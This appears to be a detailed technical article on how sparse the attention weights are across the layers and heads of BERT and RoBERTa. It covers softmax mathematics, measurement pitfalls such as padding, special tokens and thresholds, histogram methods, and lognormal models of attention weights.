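# Measuring how sparse attention weights are across the layers and heads of BERT and RoBERTa

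## Attention weights, layers and heads in BERT and RoBERTa

BERT and RoBERTa are neural networks that convert text into vectors, lists of numbers that other programs can use to classify the text or answer questions about it. Google released BERT in 2018. Researchers at Facebook AI and the University of Washington released RoBERTa in 2019, with the same design but longer and somewhat different training. Both networks split the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), keep one vector for each token, and update these vectors through a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention computes a set of positive weights over all the tokens in the input. These weights add up to 1 and set the proportions in which the network mixes information from all the tokens into that token's new vector.

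An attention head sometimes puts nearly all of its weight on three or four tokens and sometimes spreads it about evenly across all of them. Measurements of attention sparsity show how often each pattern occurs and in which layers and heads. Researchers made the main measurements between 2019 and 2021, and the results still apply to the copies people download today because the released models have not changed.

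### The two models

Both models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original transformer had an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. A token in the encoder can attend to (give attention weight to) every position, while a token in the decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) kept only the encoder, so that each token's vector could use the words on both sides of it. This is convenient for measuring sparsity because all n tokens of an input spread their attention over the same n tokens, whereas the first token in a decoder can attend only to itself.

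BERT-base has 12 layers, each of which updates the token vectors from the layer below. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism with their own parameters, so the model has 144 heads in all. Researchers often label a head by layer and number, so head 8-10 is the tenth head of the eighth layer. Each token vector has 768 entries, and the model has 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million parameters, but most of the attention measurements use BERT-base.

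BERT learned mainly by filling in blanks. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, and the network had to predict what they were from the rest of the text. In 80% of these cases the program replaced the token with a mask symbol, in 10% with a random token, and in the last 10% it left the token alone. Devlin and colleagues mixed the cases because the mask symbol never turns up when people later use the model. Since any ordinary-looking token might be one to predict, the network has to keep a useful vector for all of them. (It also means that unmasked text, on which most attention studies run, is not foreign to the model.)

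BERT was also trained on a second task, next-sentence prediction. Each training input contained two stretches of text, and the network had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source. Half the time it did, and half the time it came from somewhere else. This task is the reason for BERT's special tokens, which the software adds to the text. [CLS] comes at the start, and its final vector is used for the next-sentence prediction. [SEP] comes at the end of each stretch. These tokens don't correspond to words, but they occupy positions, give out attention and can receive it, like any other token.

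RoBERTa came out of an attempt to replicate BERT. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained", kept the architecture, and changed the training:

| | BERT base | RoBERTa base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | 16 GB: books and Wikipedia | over 160 GB: the same, plus news, web pages and stories |
| Tasks | masked words and next-sentence prediction | masked words only |
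| Choice of masked words | fixed in advance, ten versions of each text | new each time the network sees the text |
| Training steps | 1 million, 256 sequences each | 500,000, about 8,000 sequences each |
| Input length | 128 tokens for 90% of the steps, then 512 | up to 512 tokens throughout |
| Vocabulary | about 30,000 tokens | about 50,000 tokens, built from bytes |
| Special tokens | [CLS] and [SEP] | &lt;s&gt; and &lt;/s&gt; |

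By these figures, RoBERTa processed about sixteen times as many training sequences as BERT, and the sequences were longer. Its base model scored 87.6% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 84.3% for BERT's base model. Because the two models have the same architecture, any difference between their attention profiles has to come from the training, the vocabulary or the input format.

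BERT and RoBERTa format their input slightly differently, which affects token counts. In Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation, a pair of texts takes the form [CLS], first text, [SEP], second text, [SEP], with three special tokens. Hugging Face's format for RoBERTa has four: an opening marker, two closing markers between the texts and one more at the end. RoBERTa's opening marker takes the place of [CLS], but its final vector was not trained for next-sentence prediction, because RoBERTa's pretraining dropped that task. The two models' vocabularies also split words differently, so the same sentence can have a different number of tokens in each. That changes the uniform weight, 1/n, which is the share each of n tokens would get if attention were perfectly even.

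### One head, step by step

Suppose token i arrives at a layer with the vector $x_i$. In the first layer this is a sum of learned vectors for the token itself and for its position (BERT adds another for which of the two texts it belongs to). In later layers it is the output of the layer below. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors of 64 entries each, a query, a key and a value:

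$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \quad k_i = x_i W^K, \quad v_i = x_i W^V$$

To decide how much token i should attend to token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides by the square root of their length $d_k$. The result is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad d_k = 64$$

Here the divisor is 8. Long vectors tend to have large dot products. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because they suspected that large values would push the softmax, the next step, into a region where the network hardly learns.

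The softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(s_{il})}$$

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −2, for example, become weights of 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.01. The weights $\alpha_{i1}$ to $\alpha_{in}$ form the attention row of token i. The head then uses the row to take a weighted sum of the value vectors:

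$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Programs compute this for all tokens at once by stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices, so the head's output is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. For each token, the layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and multiplies them by another learned matrix. It adds the result to its input vector, rescales the sum, and passes it through a small feed-forward network that treats each token separately. Vaswani and colleagues used many heads because a single head has to average everything it attends to into one vector, while several heads can attend to different things in parallel.

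The softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1 but does not constrain the column sums. A column holds the weights that one token receives, so a single token can receive most of the weight in every row.

Second, only differences between scores matter, because the ratio of two weights in a row is $\exp(s_{ij} - s_{il})$. A gap of 1 makes one weight 2.7 times the other, a gap of 7 about 1,100 times, and a gap of 18.4 about a hundred million times, so moderate gaps in score are enough to make weights tiny. But if the scores in a row of 128 tokens were random with variance 1, as in the argument for the divisor, the largest weight would typically be around 6%. A head that puts 90% on one token does so because training has made some queries and keys match very closely.

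### What "sparse" means for softmax outputs

In most of computing, a list of numbers is sparse if most of its entries are exactly zero. Attention weights in BERT and RoBERTa are never sparse in this sense. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) point out in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* that the softmax is proportional to an exponential, which is always greater than zero, so even an irrelevant token gets some weight.

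The exceptions come from masking, dropout and rounding, not from what a head has learned. Masking sets a score to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. Decoders use it to block later tokens, and encoders use it to block padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length. Dropout sets a random tenth of the attention weights to zero during training, but it is off when people use the model. An extremely small weight can also round to zero because computers have limited precision.

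"Sparse" in this literature means that most weights in a row are close to zero. One way to measure this is to report the share of weights below a fixed threshold, but the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In a 128-token input, a perfectly even row gives each token a weight of about 0.008, so with a threshold of 0.01 the row would count as 100% sparse, even though it is the least sparse row possible. Other measures don't use a weight threshold, such as the row's entropy or the number of tokens it takes to reach half or nine tenths of the row's total.

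The same word also describes models whose designers built exact zeros into the attention. One method replaces the softmax. Martins and Astudillo proposed an alternative called sparsemax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), and Correia, Niculae and Martins worked with a whole family, α-entmax, in which a setting α (unrelated to the weights $\alpha_{ij}$) runs from the softmax at 1 to sparsemax at 2. At 1.5 the weight of token j is

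$$\left[\frac{s_{ij} - \tau}{2}\right]_+^2$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero, and τ is whatever cutoff makes the row sum to 1. Every token with a score at or below τ gets exactly nothing. For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −2 used above, this gives weights of 0.83, 0.17, 0 and 0, and sparsemax gives the whole weight to the first token.

Recent work applies these functions to models that process images. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) uses entmax-1.5 in every layer, and *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) swaps entmax into the last part of an already trained model without retraining. Another method keeps the softmax but restricts which tokens a head may consider. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested limiting attention to a neighbourhood around each token to save computation on long texts. BERT and RoBERTa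 use the ordinary softmax over all positions, so any near-zero weights they have are a result of training.

The word "weight" can also cause confusion. Engineers commonly call a network's parameters its weights, and they often prune them by permanently setting some to zero. Parameters, such as the entries of $W^Q$, stay the same for every text, whereas attention weights are computed anew for each one. A network with most of its parameters pruned could still spread its attention evenly, and an unpruned BERT can put nearly a whole row of attention on one token. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (Ji, Jain and colleagues, 2021) avoids the ambiguity by using the term "attention values". The paper also distinguishes its work from studies that remove entire heads or layers, since a head can have many negligible weights and still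 do something useful with the few large ones.

### Why researchers profile attention

One reason to measure sparsity is to learn what the heads do. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) call attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight is how much one token counts when the network computes the next vector for another. How the weight is spread across a row narrows down what the head could be doing. If 95% of it is on one token, the head's output is close to that token's value vector, and one can ask why that token gets so much weight. If the weight is spread evenly, the output is close to the average of all the value vectors, and no token stands out. Clark and colleagues measured how broad the attention is in each of BERT base's 144 heads and which tokens receive it.

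In *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) arrived at similar measurements from theory. They showed that the attention formula is also the update rule of a kind of Hopfield network, a model of memory that stores patterns and retrieves the one most similar to a query. A concentrated row of attention weights corresponds to retrieving a single stored pattern, an even row to averaging over all of them, and rows in between to averaging over smaller groups. They sorted BERT's heads into four classes by how many tokens it takes to make up 90% of a row's total weight.

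Attention weights only partly show how much each word contributes. Token j contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, so a large weight on a very short value vector adds little. Above the first layer, the vector at position j already mixes information from the whole text, so a weight of 0.9 on the position of the word "dog" in layer 10 is partly a weight on information from other words.

The other reason to measure sparsity is to reduce computation. A head computes n² weights for a text of n tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the number of weights. Over 144 heads, an input of 128 tokens produces about 2.4 million attention weights, and an input of 512 tokens about 38 million. If most of these weights are close to zero, most of the multiplications in the weighted sum change almost nothing, and hardware that can skip zeros could leave them out. A program that compares weights with a threshold has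 to compute the scores first, so it saves work only from the weighted sum onwards. Ji and colleagues had this use in mind when they plotted the distribution of attention weights in BERT and RoBERTa and tested how many of the small ones they could set to zero, without retraining, before accuracy fell.

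## Collecting attention weights from a model

To profile a model's attention, a researcher picks some texts, runs the model on them and saves the softmax outputs of all 144 heads. The researcher then removes the entries for padding, decides whether to keep the special tokens, and summarizes the rest in a few numbers per row, head and layer. Several of these choices change how sparse the attention appears to be.

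### Choosing texts and a model

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment followed the model's pretraining format, a pair of consecutive paragraphs with at most 128 tokens in total, but with no words masked. Most segments filled all 128 tokens, so nearly all the rows have the same length and can be compared directly.

Ji and colleagues also wanted to know how removing small weights affects accuracy, so they needed texts with right answers. They used 10,570 items from SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, and 872 sentences from SST-2, where it has to tell whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. To test word prediction, they took 480 Wikipedia paragraphs and masked one random token at a time, 15 to 25 times per paragraph, which comes to between 7,200 and 12,000 runs. (Several SQuAD questions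 share each paragraph, so the 10,570 items contain less varied text than the number suggests.)

The models used for SQuAD and SST-2 were fine-tuned, meaning they were pretrained and then trained further on one task. Fine-tuning changes the parameters and therefore the attention weights. To tell whether a difference between two profiles comes from fine-tuning or from the texts, one has to run the pretrained and fine-tuned versions on the same texts.

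Ramsauer and colleagues analysed pretrained BERT models from Hugging Face. They also trained a smaller BERT, with 12 layers of 4 heads, to see when during training each head's attention became concentrated.

| | Clark and colleagues | Ramsauer and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Models | BERT-base, pretrained | several BERT models, pretrained, and a small one of their own | BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained and fine-tuned |
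| Input length in tokens | up to 128 | 512; 128 for the small model | up to 320 on SQuAD |
| Measured on each row | attention entropy | number of tokens that make up 90% of the weight | histogram, share of tiny weights, number of tokens that make up 50% |
| Summary for each head | mean | median | mean and standard deviation |

The three studies differ in length, measure and summary, so their numbers are not directly comparable, even for the same heads of the same model.

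### Running the model and reading out the weights

Hugging Face's Transformers library returns the attention weights if the user sets `output_attentions=True`. According to Hugging Face's BERT documentation, it returns the weights after the softmax, as one array per layer with dimensions batch size × heads × n × n. BERT-base therefore gives 12 arrays. Python counts from zero, so head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) is at index 9 of the heads dimension in the array at index 7. It is easy to pick the wrong head when checking a published result.

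Since the main studies appeared, the Hugging Face library has added faster ways of computing attention, some of which do not return the weights. According to *Attention backends*, a page of the library's current documentation, basic attention builds the full n × n matrix in memory, whereas the optimised versions rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. FlashAttention-2, for example, processes the matrix in small blocks. The output is the same, but the program may never hold a complete row of weights to return. In the library's interface for attention functions, returning the weights is optional.

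Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* documentation describes the basic version, `eager`, as a simple matrix multiplication with no optimisation. The default in recent versions is `sdpa`, a PyTorch function that automatically picks a fast method. When Hugging Face added `sdpa` to BERT in 2024, in *Add support for sdpa*, it warned in the documentation that `sdpa` did not support `output_attentions=True` and that the library would switch to the slower `eager` code. Some versions stop with an error instead. It is safest to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, which works whatever the default is.

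Dropout and numerical precision can also spoil the data. Dropout is meant only for training, but if the model is still in training mode, `eager` returns the weights after dropout, with about a tenth of them set to exactly zero and the others scaled up to compensate. Adding up each row is a quick test, because every total should be 1, apart from rounding. Precision matters for very small weights. The smallest positive number in the 16-bit format fp16 is about 0.00000006, so a histogram that goes down to $10^{-8}$, like those of Ji and colleagues, needs 32-bit numbers.

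The 37.7 million weights from one text of 512 tokens, BERT's maximum, take up 151 megabytes at 32 bits each. In the code that Ji and colleagues released, StonyBrookNLP's *Attention Sparsity Analyzer*, a SQuAD input has at most 320 tokens, and each head produces a map of 320 × 320 weights. At that size, all 10,570 items would produce about 156 billion weights and fill more than 600 gigabytes, which exceeds the 377 gigabytes of memory on Ji and colleagues' server.

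A single 512-token text produces 37.7 million attention weights, so a program has to process a few texts at a time, update its running totals and discard the weights. A histogram only requires a count for each bin, while a median requires one value per row, or 73,728 values for a text of that length. The StonyBrookNLP code has one option that saves the weights for a sample of, say, 100 items, another that plots histograms for the whole dataset without saving the weights first, and a third that sets weights below a chosen threshold to zero while the model runs. To add the threshold option, the group modified the attention code itself, and the installation includes a copy of the Transformers library. Running the model over a complete dataset took them about four hours on average.

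### Padding and special tokens

Programs usually process several texts at once and pad the shorter ones to a common length. The user supplies an attention mask, a list with 1 for each real token and 0 for each padding token, and the library uses it to give padding tokens an attention weight of exactly zero.

These zeros don't reflect anything the model learned, but a program that counts small weights will include them unless someone removes them. If a 25-token sentence from a film review is padded to the batch length of 128, 103 of the 128 weights in every row are zero. The attention would then seem about 80% sparse even if each head spread its weight evenly over the sentence.

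Padding tokens have rows as well as columns in the attention map, and both should be removed. The mask stops other tokens from attending to padding, but each padding token still has a query and distributes its weight over the real tokens. These rows do not affect the model's output for the text. In the example, removing both leaves 25 × 25 of the 128 × 128 entries, less than 4% of the map. Running one text at a time without padding avoids the problem but is slower. Ji and colleagues do not explain in their paper how they treated padding, so anyone comparing their shares of tiny weights with new measurements should check this in the code first.

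Special tokens are a harder case because they are real inputs, and BERT's heads often give them a lot of weight. Suppose a row puts 0.9 on [SEP] and 0.001 on each of 100 words. With [SEP] included, the row is very concentrated. If one removes [SEP] and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, each word gets 0.01 and the row is perfectly even.

Both descriptions are correct. Someone who wants to skip small weights to save computation should keep the special tokens, since the head computes with the row that includes them. Someone who wants to know how the head distributes weight among words has reason to leave them out, but should report how much weight they held. If 99% of a row was on [SEP], the pattern over the remaining tokens has very little influence on the head's output.

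Ji and colleagues kept the special tokens in their histograms. Clark and colleagues included them when they measured how broad each head's attention is, but ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when they tested whether a head picks out grammatical relations, such as the verb that belongs to an object. (For most heads this made little difference to the accuracy.)

For the grammar tests, they also had to convert weights between tokens into weights between words, because BERT splits about 8% of the words in their data into several pieces. They added up the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the rows coming from those pieces. If "embeddings" consists of three tokens that receive 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 from another token, the word receives 0.4. After both steps, each word's weights still sum to 1. The conversion affects measures of sparsity, because adding up columns makes a row look more concentrated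 and averaging rows tends to make it look broader. A profile by words will therefore differ slightly from a profile by tokens.

### Summarising rows, heads and layers

At this point each head has one row of weights for every token in every text. There are two ways to get from there to a single number for the head: measure each row and average the results, or average the rows and measure the result. These can give very different answers. Here are two tokens in a four-token text, each with almost all its weight on a different token:

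| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Entropy | Tokens needed for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First row | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Second row | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 2 |

Entropy is low when attention is concentrated. The mean of the two tokens' entropies is 0.17, but the entropy of their averaged row is 0.79, although neither token's attention matches that row. Averaging the rows first never gives a lower value than averaging the entropies, because entropy is a concave function.

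The effect can be extreme with more rows. If each of 128 tokens in a head puts all its weight on a different token, every row has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible, and 127 of its 128 weights are zero. Averaging the rows gives 128 equal weights of 1/128, none of them zero, with an entropy of 4.85, the highest possible for that length. Heads that mostly attend to the previous or next token come close to this, and BERT has several.

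Averaging over heads also makes attention look less sparse. A heat map of the average of a layer's 12 heads can look diffuse even if each head is sharply focused on a different token. All three studies measured individual rows before averaging.

A mean can misrepresent a head whose rows differ widely. If half the rows need 1 token to reach 50% of their attention weight and the other half need 39, the mean is 20, even though no row needs 20 tokens. Ji and colleagues plotted the standard deviation next to the mean, which would reveal such a head. Ramsauer and colleagues classified heads by the median but also plotted the full distribution for each head.

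A 512-token text has four times as many rows of attention weights as a 128-token text, and sixteen times as many weights. If the texts differ in length and their weights are pooled to compute the share below a threshold, the long texts will largely determine the result. Computing the share for each text and then averaging the shares avoids this.

### Input length and thresholds

Length also changes the individual weights. Each row must sum to 1, so the average weight shrinks as tokens are added. The uniform weight is 0.0078 for 128 tokens and 0.00195 for 512. A fixed threshold such as 0.001, which Ji and colleagues used in many of their experiments, is about an eighth of the uniform weight at 128 tokens and about half of it at 512, so a weight can be closer to uniform and still count as tiny in the longer input.

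A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a head has learned nothing, and its attention scores are random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. In a long row, the expected share of weights below a threshold t is then approximately

$$\Phi\left(\ln(tn) + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a threshold of 0.001 this gives:

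| Tokens in the input | Uniform weight | Threshold as a share of the uniform weight | Expected share of weights below 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 13% | 6% |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 32% | 26% |
| 512 | 0.00195 | 51% | 43% |

The head behaves the same way in all three cases, but its attention seems seven times as sparse at 512 tokens as at 128. For a head that puts all its weight on one token, the share barely changes, from 99.2% at 128 tokens to 99.8% at 512. The distortion mostly affects broad heads and would make them look more like focused ones in longer texts.

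One remedy is to lower the threshold as the input gets longer, for example by setting it to a tenth of the uniform weight. The expected share would then be the same at every length, because t and n appear in the formula above only as a product. Ramsauer and colleagues similarly scaled their token limits with the input length N, separating their four classes of heads at N/2, N/8 and N/32. The limits are 256, 64 and 16 tokens for inputs of 512 tokens, and 64, 16 and 4 for the 128-token inputs of their own small model.

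This works well for a head that spreads its attention over a constant fraction of the text, but not for one that attends to a constant number of tokens. A head that always reaches 90% with 10 tokens would be in the most concentrated class for a 512-token text and in the next one for a 128-token text. I don't think any choice of limits solves this, since heads of both kinds exist.

 No single rule suits both, so the practical solution is to compare heads and models on inputs of equal length.

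The length of a model's training sequences may also affect how sparse its attention weights are. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens each, using maximum sequence lengths from 256 to 8,192 tokens. They then ran all the models on the same held-out texts of 8,192 tokens and counted the attention weights below $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. At all three thresholds, the models trained on longer sequences had more near-zero weights.

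Every model processed inputs of the same length, so the difference cannot come from the uniform weight shrinking as inputs get longer. Muhtar and colleagues found the same trend with test texts of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, which makes it less likely that the trend arose only because models trained on short sequences behave oddly on much longer texts. They computed attention entropy for each row before averaging, and it fell as training length rose.

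The absolute shares are less informative than the trend. At 8,192 tokens, a row with uniform attention has weights of about 0.00012, all below the $10^{-3}$ threshold. These models are also decoders, in which tokens cannot attend to later ones. Taken literally, the paper's formula counts all positions in the map, including the masked half, which is zero in every model.

The experiment concerns newer models that generate text. Besides attending in a different direction, these models encode positions with a method called RoPE, which BERT and RoBERTa don't use. Muhtar and colleagues offer RoPE as part of the explanation for the result because it tends to lower the scores of distant tokens. The result still suggests one possible reason for differences between BERT and RoBERTa, since BERT was trained mostly on shorter sequences. Testing that would require training otherwise identical encoders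 on sequences of different lengths.

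## Histograms and cumulative histograms of attention weights

A histogram shows how many of a head's attention weights are large, small or almost zero. Ji and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier studies of attention had not plotted the weights in individual attention rows. Each of their plots shows one head, with a separate histogram for every row.

### Reading the plots

In an input of 320 tokens, each token's row has 320 attention weights. The program sorts a row's weights into bins along a horizontal axis from $10^{-8}$ to 1 and divides the number in each bin by 320, so a bin's height is the share of the row's weights that fall in it. The axis is logarithmic, so every factor of ten has the same width. Weights between 0.1 and 1 take up an eighth of the axis, as do weights between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$.

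Ji and colleagues drew this histogram in blue and overlaid a cumulative histogram in red. The height of the red curve at any value is the share of the row's weights that are no larger than that value, so the curve passes 0.5 at the median weight. If 80% of the weights are below $10^{-8}$, the curve is already at 0.8 at the left edge of the plot.

They drew the curves for all of a head's rows on top of each other. If the tokens in a head distribute their attention in similar ways, the curves nearly coincide, and if not, they fan out. (Ji and colleagues also turned this spread into a number, called dispersion, which a later section covers.)

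The overlapping lines make it hard to see how many rows follow each path, so a bar on the right of each plot shows how the rows are distributed by threshold share. A row's threshold share is the proportion of its weights below a chosen threshold, here $10^{-8}$. Each cell of the bar gives the fraction of rows whose threshold share falls in that range. For example, a cell marked 0.96 between 0.9 and 1.0 means that in 96% of the rows, at least 90% of the weights are below $10^{-8}$.

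Pooling all the weights of a head into one histogram would be simpler, but it can hide large differences between rows. Suppose half of the weights in a head are below $10^{-8}$. Every row might have half its weights below that value, or half the rows might have nearly all of theirs below it and the other half none. Both cases could produce the same pooled histogram, but the bar would be different.

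A linear axis would hide the differences between small weights. The weights in a row sum to 1, so at most 100 of them can be 0.01 or more. In a row of 512 tokens, at least 412 weights therefore fall in the first hundredth of a linear axis, in any head. Weights of 0.001 and $10^{-8}$ would be almost indistinguishable there, whereas on the logarithmic axis they are five eighths of the width apart.

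The logarithmic axis, however, gives a lot of space to weights that hardly affect the output. All the weights below $10^{-8}$ in a 512-token row add up to less than 0.00001. Large weights are easy to miss, because a token that receives 97% of the attention in a 320-token row still accounts for only 0.3% of the weights counted. The cumulative curve also counts weights rather than adding them up. If it reaches 0.99 at 0.001, then 99% of the tokens receive at most 0.001 of the attention each, but that point doesn't show how the rest of the attention is divided.

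### Three heads of RoBERTa

Ji and colleagues chose three heads of pretrained RoBERTa as examples. The first head's histogram has a single hump on the logarithmic axis, the shape they found in most heads. They called this shape "lognormal-like" because the logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The term describes how the plots look, and they did not report a statistical test of the fit.

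The second head is far sparser. In 96% of its rows, 90% to 100% of the weights are below $10^{-8}$. The few remaining weights are spread about evenly across the plot between $10^{-8}$ and 1. A small group of rows is less sparse. Ji and colleagues traced such outliers mostly to special tokens, function words and punctuation, which a later section discusses.

Ji and colleagues describe the tokens in this head as attending only slightly to others, which is true of most pairs of tokens but cannot be true of all, because each row must sum to 1. In a row of 320 tokens with 90% of the weights below $10^{-8}$, the other 32 tokens share practically all the attention. At least one of them must get 3% or more, which is about three million times the threshold. A ratio that large requires a difference in attention score of about 15. Padding could add exact zeros to the count of small weights, but on the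 same texts it would add them equally to every head, so it could not explain why this head differs so much from the first.

In the third head, some tokens give tiny weights to many more tokens than others do, so the cumulative curves spread apart and the side bar has rows at several levels.

### Why the histogram is often bell-shaped

The shape has a simple explanation. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

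$$\ln \alpha_{ij} = s_{ij} - \ln \sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(s_{il})$$

Softmax exponentiates each attention score in a row and divides the results by their sum, which is the same for every weight in the row. On a logarithmic axis, the histogram of the row's weights therefore has exactly the same shape as the histogram of its scores, shifted sideways, whatever the scores are. If the weights are roughly lognormal, the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

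There is some reason to expect the scores to be roughly normally distributed. Each score is the sum of 64 products, one for each entry of the query and key, divided by 8. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many random terms tends towards a normal distribution if the terms are not too strongly related and no single term dominates.

If the scores are normal, we can also work out where the middle of the histogram should be. Suppose the scores in a row are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set their mean to 0. The expected value of $\exp(s)$ is then $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$. If the row is long enough, the sum of all n terms will be close to n times this, and its logarithm close to $\ln n + \sigma^2/2$. Subtracting this from the scores gives

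$$\ln \alpha_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(-\ln n - \frac{\sigma^2}{2},\ \sigma^2\right) \quad \text{approximately}$$

The median weight is therefore $\exp(-\sigma^2/2)$ times the uniform weight, 1/n. The mean weight is still 1/n, as it has to be, because a few large weights make up for the many small ones. The share of weights below a threshold t is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(tn) + \sigma^2/2}{\sigma}\right)$$

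where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The formula used earlier to show the effect of input length is the special case σ = 1.

Suppose there are 512 tokens and σ = 2. The uniform weight is 0.00195, and the median weight is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 times the uniform weight, or about 0.00026. With a threshold of 0.001, the fraction in the formula is (−0.67 + 2)/2 = 0.67, so about 75% of the weights fall below the threshold. The scores in this example are made up, not measured from BERT or RoBERTa.

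How much attention do these small weights hold altogether? Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, derived a formula for this from the same assumptions. In the notation used here, changing the plus sign before $\sigma^2/2$ to a minus gives the share of the row's total attention that goes to weights below t. For 512 tokens and a threshold of 0.001:

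| Standard deviation of the scores, σ | Median weight | Median as a share of the uniform weight | Weights below 0.001 | Attention these weights hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.0017 | 88% | 14% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.0012 | 61% | 43% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.00026 | 14% | 75% | 9% |

When all the scores come from the same normal distribution with σ = 2, the three quarters of tokens with the lowest weights together receive 9% of the attention. This happens even though no token is more important by design, so a high threshold share is not enough to show that a head responds to particular words.

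The largest weight also grows quickly with σ. Fu, Song and colleagues (2025) used the same assumption of normal scores in *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* to explain why softmax attention becomes sparse. The highest of n normal scores exceeds a typical one by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. For 512 tokens this formula gives 3.5σ, but it is meant for very large n, and the average gap is closer to 3σ. With σ = 2, a gap of 3σ makes the largest weight about 400 times the median, or roughly 0.1.

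### What Nahshan and colleagues proved and measured

Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva (2023) derived this more formally in *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration*. They assumed that the entries of the queries and keys are normally distributed with mean 0, and concluded that the attention weights approximately follow a lognormal distribution with the mean and variance given above when the variances are "moderate" and the inputs are long enough. Their variance σ² is the variance of a query entry times that of a key entry, plus a correction for any relation between queries and keys.

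The difficult part is the denominator of the softmax, which is a sum of lognormal quantities. No simple exact formula exists for its distribution. Nahshan and colleagues used an approximation that Fenton published in 1960, which treats the sum as lognormal too, with variance

$$\sigma_\Sigma^2 = \ln\left(\frac{e^{\sigma^2} - 1}{n} + 1\right)$$

If n is large and σ² is moderate, this is much smaller than σ², and they left it out. They therefore proved an approximation for certain conditions, without a bound on the error.

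To check the approximation, they varied the variance of the inputs and compared the mean and variance of the resulting attention weights with the predicted values. These matched closely, which shows that the approximation works when the inputs behave as assumed. The check does not show whether the queries and keys of a trained model behave that way.

They also followed a small RoBERTa model with one head per layer through its training. They defined the temperature of attention as 1/σ and proved that a row's entropy rises with it. Both fell during training. Entropy stayed high in the first layers but dropped to about zero in the middle layers. Near-zero entropy means that almost all of a row's attention goes to one token, which a moderate variance would not produce. For normally distributed scores, the expected entropy is about $\ln n - \sigma^2/2$, or 4.2 for the example of 512 tokens and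 σ = 2. The lognormal formula probably suits the first layers of this small model better than its middle layers.

Nahshan and colleagues wanted to replace the softmax with something that needs less computation on long texts. Their version applies exponentials to the queries and keys separately, which avoids computing all n² weights. They tuned it so that the variance of the log weights matches the softmax's. The two histograms then look very similar, with slightly different centres because only the variances were matched. They combined this method with ordinary attention within short blocks of text. A RoBERTa-base model trained this way averaged 86.9% on four language tasks, compared with 87.0% for the softmax. Without the block attention, it averaged 85.4%.

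This is only weak evidence that the lognormal shape matters for accuracy, because several other replacements in the comparison scored between 85% and 87% without being designed to match that shape.

### Where normal scores stop being a good model

The derivation replaces a sum of n random terms with its expected value, which works only if the sum doesn't vary much from row to row. For 512 tokens and σ = 2, the sum's standard deviation is about a third of its mean, which moves the histogram slightly. At σ = 3, the standard deviation is four times the mean. Most of the sum then comes from a few of the largest scores, and the formula no longer reliably predicts the position of the middle of the histogram.

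Nahshan and colleagues place the moderate range at variances up to about 1, so σ = 2, with a variance of 4, is already outside it. Longer rows extend the range. Tzachristas and colleagues drew 10,000 normal scores at a time, 1,000 times for each value of σ, and counted how many tokens it took to hold 99% of the attention. The formula based on normal scores was accurate to within 0.1% up to σ = 2.2. By σ = 3 it was about 3% too low. (Their text gives an accuracy of 0.1% for the whole range, but their table shows the larger error.)

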